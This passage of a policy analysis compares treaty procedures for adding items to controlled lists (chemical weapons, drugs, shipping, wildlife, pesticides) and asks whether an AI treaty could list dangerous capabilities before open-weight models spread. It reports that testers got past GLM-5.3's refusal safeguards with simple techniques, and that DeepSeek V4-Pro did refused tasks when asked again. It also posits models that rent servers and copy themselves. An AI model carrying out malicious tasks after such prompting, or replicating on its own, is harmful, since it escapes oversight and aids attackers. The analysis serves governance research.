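The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure that covers new entries. Under Article XV, a government sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. It binds every party 180 days after the OPCW notifies them of the approval. The process can take about 12 months.

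Parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. ChemistryViews identifies the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of these agents that October, and the Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia then objected, which sent the matter to the yearly Conference. Russia relented after proposing chemicals of its own, according to Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok*, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports "months of wrangling" beforehand, while UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) describes the outcome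 as an important example of cooperation.

The Conference voted on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). They took effect 20 months after the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal. Without the objection, they could have taken effect about eight months earlier, around October 2019. Costanzi Research confirms that the last 180 days ran from the OPCW's notice. The OPCW used part of that time to explain to governments what they would have to declare, in its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

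This 20-month delay did less damage than it would have under the Stockholm Convention, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists only determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. The Salisbury attack therefore breached the treaty if a state carried it out, even though the chemical was not yet listed. An AI treaty could likewise ban a harmful use in general terms and use its annex only for inspection duties, so that a slow listing would delay inspections but not the ban.

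### Silence as consent in shipping

Amendments to the main shipping safety treaty used to need explicit acceptance by two thirds of its parties. None of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 got it, mostly because governments never got round to replying. The 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) reversed the default for most of its technical rules. An amendment to these rules now counts as accepted unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, but governments can shorten this to one year when they adopt the amendment. It takes effect six months after acceptance, except for parties that objected.

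The security code for ships and ports took effect little more than the minimum 18 months after it was adopted. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2002, in response to the attacks of September 2001, and it took effect on 1 July 2004. They had already spent 15 months writing it, so the whole process took nearly three years even with urgent political backing.

The tonnage rule is a working example of the weighted veto that an AI treaty might give to governments with most of the world's AI computing power. Shipping is easier to measure than computing power, since each ship has a flag and a published tonnage. A country's share of computing power changes quickly, and its government might prefer to keep the figure secret.

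### Drug scheduling and provisional control

Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and the 53-country Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on whether to control it. Each party to the treaty must apply the decision as soon as it receives notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but must apply the controls in the meantime. WHO's experts reviewed the opioid carfentanil in November 2017, and the Commission voted to control it in March 2018.

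The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances is slower and gives parties more leeway. Two thirds of the Commission's members must vote to add a substance, and the decision takes effect after 180 days. Within that time, a party may give notice that it cannot apply all the controls, but it must still apply a minimum set. The Commission added the stimulant mephedrone in March 2015, nine months after WHO's experts recommended the listing. The United Kingdom had banned the drug in April 2010. Most of the nearly five years between the UK ban and the listing passed before the formal recommendation, when no deadline applied.

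Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can also impose provisional control, requiring all parties to treat a substance as one of the most strictly controlled drugs while WHO is still reviewing it. Under the 1971 treaty, each party need only consider doing this for itself. The Commission seldom needs its power because its ordinary procedure is quick and many governments act first under their own laws.

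Temporary controls can last for years. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration placed all drugs closely related to fentanyl under the strictest controls, using a temporary order that could last two years. Congress extended the controls several times and made them permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after they began. Scientists complained that they covered untested substances, some of which might be harmless or useful as medicines. An AI treaty with provisional listings would need an end date that politicians could not easily postpone, or a rule that required a new test for each extension.

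### Wildlife votes between meetings

CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, lets its parties change its lists at a Conference every two or three years, or by post between Conferences. A change adopted by a two-thirds vote at a Conference takes effect 90 days later for every party that hasn't entered a reservation. Parties voted in autumn 2016 to ban commercial trade in wild pangolins, and the ban applied from 2 January 2017. Proposals have to arrive 150 days before the meeting, so the process took about eight months from the proposal deadline to the ban.

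The postal procedure gives parties 60 days to comment and then 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the change takes effect 90 days later, about six months after the start. One objection forces a postal vote, which adds 60 days. At least half of the 185 parties must take part in that vote, or the proposal goes to the next Conference.

A government that does not reply helps a proposal pass under SOLAS or the Chemical Weapons Convention but hinders it in a CITES postal vote. For an AI treaty's lists to be changed quickly, the treaty would have to count silence as acceptance, as the first two do, because many small governments have nobody to evaluate a test of an AI model and would probably not reply.

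### Lists that change on a calendar

WHO updates its list of flu vaccine strains twice a year without a vote by governments. Flu viruses mutate, so its experts choose the strains each February for the next northern winter and each September for the next southern winter. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect and analyse samples all year. The experts must choose about six months before the season because manufacturers need that long to make the vaccine.

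Even this system can miss a change. In February 2014 the experts kept the existing H3N2 strain for the northern vaccine. A different variant then spread, and in the United States that winter's vaccine cut the risk of needing a doctor for flu by only about 19 per cent. The experts had already chosen a better match for the southern hemisphere in September, seven months after the original choice, but the factories could not have remade the northern doses in time under any amendment procedure.

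WHO can move quickly partly because governments have already decided whether to vaccinate and who pays, and because its advice is not binding. A treaty could divide decisions in a similar way, with governments listing a capability once and experts replacing the tests for it every six months.

The World Anti-Doping Agency revises its list of banned substances every year. It publishes the new list by 1 October, and athletes must follow it from 1 January. An annex to a UNESCO treaty contains the same list, and changes to it are approved unless two thirds of the parties object within 45 days. So the agency's experts can in effect amend a treaty within months, though individual states can decline the changes.

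Many of the list's entries also cover substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect. In 2003 a Californian laboratory identified THG, a steroid designed to escape detection. It was not named on any list, but sports bodies punished athletes who had used it because it was closely related to listed steroids. An AI annex could cover "systems with similar abilities" in the same way. However, comparing two AI systems takes a new round of tests, whereas chemists can compare two molecules on paper.

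Acting quickly caused problems for the World Anti-Doping Agency when it banned meldonium, a heart drug, from 1 January 2016, three and a half months after publishing the change. By mid-April more than 170 samples had tested positive. Some athletes said they had stopped taking the drug before the ban, and the agency admitted that nobody knew how long traces stay in the body. It then told sports bodies that they could put some cases on hold until studies were complete. A longer review would probably have raised the question of how long traces remain before the ban took effect.

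Broad entries don't always save time either. In *Toxic Pesticide Chlorpyrifos and Large Chemical Group Set for Global Bans*, IPEN, a network of campaign groups, argues for listing related chemicals together because listing them one at a time takes so long. But deciding which molecules belonged in a group delayed the listing of both the short-chain and the medium-chain paraffins.

### Chrysotile asbestos

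Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and WHO has said so for decades. The Rotterdam Convention's expert committee recommended listing it. A listing would require exporters to find out whether a country was willing to import chrysotile and to respect the answer, but would not ban it. The Conference first considered the recommendation in 2006, but all ten of its meetings from then through 2025 failed to list chrysotile, because the treaty requires consensus and a few governments, mostly of countries that mine or use it, objected each time. Russia and Kazakhstan have been the most persistent. Canada also objected until it changed its policy in 2012.

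None of this delay came from missing evidence or a lack of meetings, and a listing would take effect quickly once agreed. In May 2025 the same Conference listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a formulation of fenthion, and the listings became binding on every party on 22 October, according to the depositary notice (United Nations, 2025). After parties agree to a listing, it takes effect more than a year sooner under the Rotterdam Convention than under the Stockholm Convention.

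IISD's *BRS COPs Address Convention Efficacy, Compliance, Resource Mobilization* reports that at the two treaties' 2023 Conferences, the Stockholm parties listed all three chemicals their experts had recommended, while the Rotterdam parties listed one of seven. Many of the same governments attended both. Stockholm's rules let a government opt out of a listing it dislikes, and three quarters of the parties can outvote it, so it gains little by opposing the listing. Under the Rotterdam rules a listing binds everyone, so each government has a reason to block what it doesn't want. The chemicals were different, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

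In 2023, supporters of reform proposed a new Rotterdam annex for chemicals that most but not all parties wanted to list. The proposal needed a 75 per cent majority and did not get it. The carbosulfan and fenthion listings show that blocked chemicals can eventually be listed, but a consensus rule may be very hard to change once it is in a treaty.

### The procedures compared

The starting points in this table differ, because some procedures have a formal proposal and others begin with an expert review.

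| Procedure | Rule | Shortest realistic time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm annexes | Three expert stages, a Conference vote, then a year after notice | About 4 years from screening | 48 to 145 months in six cases |
| Montreal adjustments | Six months' circulation, a vote, then six months after notice | 13 months from proposal | At least 14 months (1995–96) |
| Chemical weapons, simplified procedure | 90 days for the Council, 90 to object, then 180 | 12 months from proposal | 20 months (Novichok agents, 2018–20) |
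| Narcotic drugs, 1961 | Commission vote, binding on receipt of notice | 4 months from WHO's review; less with provisional control | 4 months to the vote (carfentanil, 2017–18) |
| Psychotropic drugs, 1971 | Two-thirds vote, then 180 days after notice | 10 months from WHO's review | 9 months to the vote, then at least 6 (mephedrone, 2014–15) |
| Shipping safety | At least 12 months to object, then 6 | 18 months from the vote | 18½ months (security code, 2002–04) |
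| CITES Conference | Two-thirds vote, then 90 days | 8 months from proposal | About 8 months (pangolins, 2016–17) |
| CITES by post | 60 days to comment, 30 to object, then 90 | 6 months, or 8 with a vote | Parties rarely use it |
| Rotterdam annex | Consensus, on a date set by the Conference | 5 months from the vote | 5½ months for two pesticides (2025); chrysotile unlisted after 19 years |
| Flu vaccine strains | Experts choose twice a year | 5 to 7 months between choices | 7 months to change the H3N2 strain (2014) |
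| Anti-doping list | Yearly, with three months' notice | 3 months from publication | 3½ months (meldonium, 2015–16) |

Outside the Stockholm system, most of these procedures can finish within 18 months. That timescale is a fairer guide to what treaty law allows than the chlorpyrifos case, although easy cases lower the average. Novichok agents, for example, had no commercial or agricultural use. Listing a widely used AI capability would meet far more resistance.

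### One capability, three procedures

Suppose a treaty is in force by January 2028 and a party proposes to list AI systems that can, without human help, rent servers, copy themselves onto them and earn enough money to keep running. As evidence, it cites a controlled test in which one large commercial model did all of this. No freely downloadable model could, so the party proposes to exempt those models.

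If the test was sound, only the failures need retesting, because the exemption depends on them. The example assumes a retest every six months. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple in that time. The Stockholm-style body follows the Stockholm Convention's meeting schedule, the tacit-acceptance procedure uses the deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the provisional procedure lets a standing council impose controls within a month, for up to 14 months.

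| Month | Stockholm-style | Tacit acceptance | Provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (January 2028) | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal |
| 1 (February 2028) | Waiting for the committee | Council studies the evidence | Temporary controls begin |
| 3 (April 2028) | Waiting for the committee | Council recommends listing; 90 days to object | Full review under way |
| 6 (July 2028) | **Retest due** | **Retest due**; no objections, so notice goes out | **Retest due** |
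| 8 (September 2028) | Committee screens the proposal | Governments prepare national rules | Experts circulate a draft |
| 12 (January 2029) | **Second retest due** | Listing binds all parties; **second retest due** | Review ends; **second retest due** |
| 13 (February 2029) | Drafting the risk profile | In force | Parties vote on a permanent listing |
| 20 (September 2029) | Risk profile adopted; 3 retests so far | In force | In force if the vote passed |
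| 32 (September 2030) | Committee recommends listing; 5 retests | In force | In force |
| 40 (May 2031) | Conference votes; 6 retests | In force | In force |
| 47 (December 2031) | Notice goes out; 7 retests | In force | In force |
| 59 (December 2032) | Listing binds most parties; 9 retests | In force | In force |

Now suppose that a downloadable model gains the ability in month 10, and the retest in month 12 shows that the exemption is wrong. The Stockholm-style committee can correct its draft in month 20, but neither the downloadable model nor the commercial one faces any controls until month 59. Under tacit acceptance, the listing takes effect in month 12 with the exemption still in it, and removing the exemption by the same route would take until month 24 unless the council had the power to suspend it. The provisional procedure does best because the parties can drop the exemption when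 they vote in month 13.

The ranking would be reversed if the mistake had instead been a fault in the test that produced the original success. The provisional controls would then have restricted commercial models for five months before the first retest exposed the fault. Under tacit acceptance, the fault would have come to light just before the notice went out, with no controls yet in force.

An objection would also change the tacit-acceptance column. If one party objected in month 5, the proposal would go to a yearly Conference, perhaps in month 10, and could not bind anyone before about month 17. If that Conference needed consensus and the party kept objecting, the listing might never happen.

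The Stockholm column assumes good timing and no disputes. A party that proposed the listing a year earlier, in January 2027, would gain no time. The committee would finish in September 2029, four months after that year's Conference, and the proposal would have to wait until the 2031 Conference.

### What better law could remove

Of the 59 months in the Stockholm column, eight pass before the committee first meets, eight between its recommendation and the Conference, and 19 after the vote. These 35 months require no expert review, and better rules could remove most of them. A standing body could start work at once, parties could vote in writing, and the depositary could send its notice within two weeks. The other 24 months are two yearly review stages, which together might take one year if the committee met whenever a draft was ready. With six months for national legislation, the whole process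 would take about 18 months.

Shortening the process much further would mean doing less of the work. Testers need time to build a realistic test, and the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on its hardest simulated network. The meldonium cases suggest that a rule can be hard to enforce when it takes effect before the necessary studies are done. Governments also need time to write national rules, and a shorter deadline may only lead to more opt-outs like the EU's on UV-328. Standing assessments like those under the Montreal Protocol move some of the testing to before the proposal, but the testing still has to be done.

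A voting rule can settle a dispute over a listing even when governments still disagree. It would have listed chrysotile years ago if three quarters of the Rotterdam parties had supported the listing, and it might have settled the dispute over the short-chain paraffins by 2010. But a government that loses a vote can opt out of the listing, ignore it or leave the treaty. The other Rotterdam parties could regulate their own trade in chrysotile without Russia. If the United States or China refused to apply a listing of an AI capability, however, many of the most capable systems would be outside it, no matter how quickly the other parties had voted.

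## Whether a late listing still has an effect

Even if a vote overrules an objector, the listing may come too late, because the capability may spread before the listing binds anyone. In its July report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same phrase and adds that measures adopted before the evidence is clear may be ineffective.

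The panel calls the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, all of which could produce evidence sooner. But monitoring helps least with models that people download and run themselves, because the developers can't see how people use them.

### One developer, several developers, everyone

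While a single company has the capability, a listing can control almost everything about it. The treaty could require the company to guard the weights, choose its customers carefully, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Anthropic did some of this voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. It describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A treaty would have added little at that point, except to stop Anthropic from lifting these restrictions and to bind the next developer.

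OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute has seen since testing began. One company's caution protects the public only until a less cautious competitor catches up, so a common rule becomes more valuable once several companies have a capability. The rule would also need few governments, since institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025 by the panel's count, which is broader than Iacono's.

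A listing loses most of its effect when a developer publishes the model's weights. AISI notes that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Some safeguards remain in the model itself, but they are weak. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the Chinese company Z.ai said it had given its GLM-5.3 model several layers of protection, including training to refuse malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a reason to publish that comparison. But AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task and then did it when the testers asked again a few times.

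A rule can therefore control the model itself only until publication, which can come some time after the launch. In August, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A listing already in force could have required an independent test during that stage and allowed publication only if the model passed.

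### How far downloadable models trail

Several groups, including AISI, Epoch AI and CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation), have measured how long the best downloadable models take to match the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3.

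| Measurement | Downloadable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, the same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
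| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | Several | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks deserve particular attention because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The gap can disappear on public ones. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's index still put the model half a year behind, but a committee that looked only at CyberGym would have concluded that it had no time left.

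When the panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). He may be right, because each generation of models can do more harm than the last, but it isn't clear that the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

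Experts also disagree about whether anyone can yet download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that similarly capable models "have now arrived". But if Barry counts his six or seven months back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, which came just before Mythos Preview. This difference of a few months matters less for a treaty than the fact that nearly all the detailed measurements concern cyber capability. AISI warns against applying its result to anything else, and the gap for biology could be much longer or shorter.

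### How fast the price falls

AISI also compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well on the short tasks, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, about two and a half times less. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rate of decline, and the comparison uses advertised prices for tasks that were easy for both models. Still, price matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying, since $1,000 pays for 80 such tasks at the Opus 4.5 price and about 3,600 at the V4-Pro price.

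Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computation over time. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the general index, and Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model from January 2026, scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 11 times fewer. If the estimates are roughly right, a capability that first appeared well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was available below it within six months. A compute threshold can therefore be late in the same way as a listing.

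The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Until a capable model fits on a home computer, many users have to rent computing power, and a treaty could put duties on the companies that rent it out. After that, users can run the model without involving anyone else.

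### Setting the gap against the procedures

Suppose a party proposes a listing on the day a closed model first shows the capability, and a downloadable equivalent follows 4 to 10 months later.

| Procedure | Listing binds parties in | Compared with the downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional controls by a standing council | Month 1 | 3 to 9 months earlier |
| CITES-style postal procedure, no objection | Month 6 | Between 4 months earlier and 2 months later |
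| Tacit acceptance, no objection | Month 12 | 2 to 8 months later |
| Stockholm-style review with the waiting removed | Month 18 | 8 to 14 months later |
| Stockholm-style review as it stands | Month 59 | 49 to 55 months later |

Only provisional controls reliably take effect before a downloadable model appears, and only if a party proposes the listing promptly. AISI partly confirmed OpenAI's finding about Astra three months after OpenAI announced it. If a party had waited for similar confirmation, provisional controls would have begun in month 4, when a downloadable model might appear. Tacit acceptance is too slow across the whole range of dates when such a model might appear, although it is one of the fastest procedures states have used to add something new to a treaty list.

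### What a late listing can still do

The most useful thing a late listing can still do is control later models. Suppose a downloadable model gains the listed capability in month 6 and the listing binds developers in month 12. Models published in between cannot be recalled, but a developer that wants to publish a stronger one in month 13 must first meet the treaty's conditions. How much this helps depends on how long the earlier models stay dangerous.

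Old models may become less dangerous for network intrusion as defenders repair the flaws those models can find. But repairs take time and can help attackers. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People can also make an old model more capable by retraining it or connecting it to better tools. A committee acting late would worry more about a biological capability, because the human body can't be patched like software. If a model published in 2027 could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it might be just as dangerous in 2035.

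A late listing could also require companies that sell access to a downloadable model on their own servers to screen requests and report attacks, even though the same weights are free elsewhere. That wouldn't stop a capable criminal group with its own hardware, but it would make misuse harder for people who rely on rented services. If Epoch's estimate holds for dangerous capabilities, such a rule would work best for about a year after a capability first appears. A listing in month 12 would arrive just as people began to be able to avoid the rule by running models with that capability on home computers.

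Finally, a listing can make national rules match. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly doesn't yet cover downloadable ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A treaty could require every party to apply the same test before a developer publishes weights. This requirement would still be useful years after the first dangerous model appeared, provided the countries where developers work had agreed to it.

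### Pollutants and copied files

Parties to the Stockholm Convention have good reason to tolerate late decisions. Suppose factories would release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year for the next 20 years. An immediate ban would prevent 2,000 tonnes, and a ban five years late would still prevent 1,500. The pollutant already released also breaks down slowly. With a half-life of six months, the Convention's cut-off for persistence in soil, less than 2 per cent remains after three years.

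If 100 people a month download a dangerous AI model and a ban takes effect after five months, 500 copies already exist, and anyone who has one can easily share it with everybody else. The ban prevents most of the official downloads but hardly reduces the danger. A late ban does more against a pollutant, because the harm grows with the quantity released and each extra tonne has to come from a factory that an inspector can visit. The harm from model weights depends mainly on whether the people who would misuse them can get a copy, and copies do not break down over time.

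The comparison with a tonne of pollutant works better for new models than for retrained versions of old ones. Training a leading model from scratch still takes a lot of expensive hardware, and few companies can do it, so a treaty can stop new models much as it stops production at a factory. But people can retrain old models from copies they already have, using far less computing power.

### Listing from a forecast

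If a procedure takes longer than a capability takes to spread, governments can still be on time by starting before the capability exists. If the capability takes six months to spread, a party would have to propose the listing six months before any model shows the capability under a 12-month procedure, and 53 months before under a 59-month procedure.

At METR's latest rate of progress, models will be able to carry out an attack that would take an expert 1,000 hours in about 19 months, or in about 36 months at the historical rate. For the listing to take effect by then, a party using the faster procedure could wait at least another year before proposing it, while a party using the slower one should have proposed it between 17 and 34 months ago. Parties therefore have to make much bolder forecasts under a slow procedure than under a fast one, which is at odds with slow review's reputation for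 caution.

Supporters of early listing can point to some good short-range forecasts. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 four months later. But a listing also needs a forecast of harm, which is much harder to judge. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes his earlier verdict that such warnings seemed to be wrong. He had argued that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He even thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview.

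A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", then strained emergency response teams. By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He reads the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. He also notes that an attack needs several steps to succeed. The Firefox attacks, for example, work only if someone sets up a malicious website and the victim visits it.

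Lambert is right that people should check these warnings against what happens, but the evidence doesn't support his claim about April. Defenders had months to use Mythos Preview before the public could download GLM-5.3, and they found thousands of flaws in that time. If little happened in September, the delay may be part of the reason. Nobody knows what criminals would have done with such a model in April, when those flaws were still open.

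Acting on a mistaken forecast would also do harm. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A treaty that had banned downloadable models with strong cyber skills in 2025 might have deprived Hugging Face of that help. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks such benefits are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

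Governments could make a wrong forecast less damaging by agreeing on a listing in advance but having its controls begin only when a model passes a specified test. The listing would restrict nobody unless the danger appeared, and by then the parties would already have voted. They would still have to keep the test up to date and agree on who decides whether a model has passed, and a government that disliked the listing could raise its objections again at that point.

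### Evidence that would settle the question

Measuring the gap repeatedly on the same private tests would show which capabilities leave enough time for a listing. AISI and Epoch already do something close to this for cyber capability. With similar figures for biology and autonomous copying, drafters could judge whether a 12-month procedure would be too slow or would work with little time to spare.

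It would be harder to learn whether old models stay dangerous. For each serious incident, investigators could record which model the attackers used and when its developer published it. A listing that takes effect in 2028 can still prevent many attacks if criminals that year mostly use models from 2028, but it will prevent far fewer if most of them still use GLM-5.3. Attackers will often hide which model they used, but they sometimes leave logs behind, and the companies that rent out computing power may have records.

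Resolving the dispute over forecasts requires predictions that could clearly turn out wrong. Before a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model, forecasters could state how many serious incidents they expect in the next six months, with and without publication. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because the developer either publishes the weights or does not. A single release would prove little, since attacks may rise for other reasons, but ten or twenty releases should show whether incidents tend to jump when weights become public.
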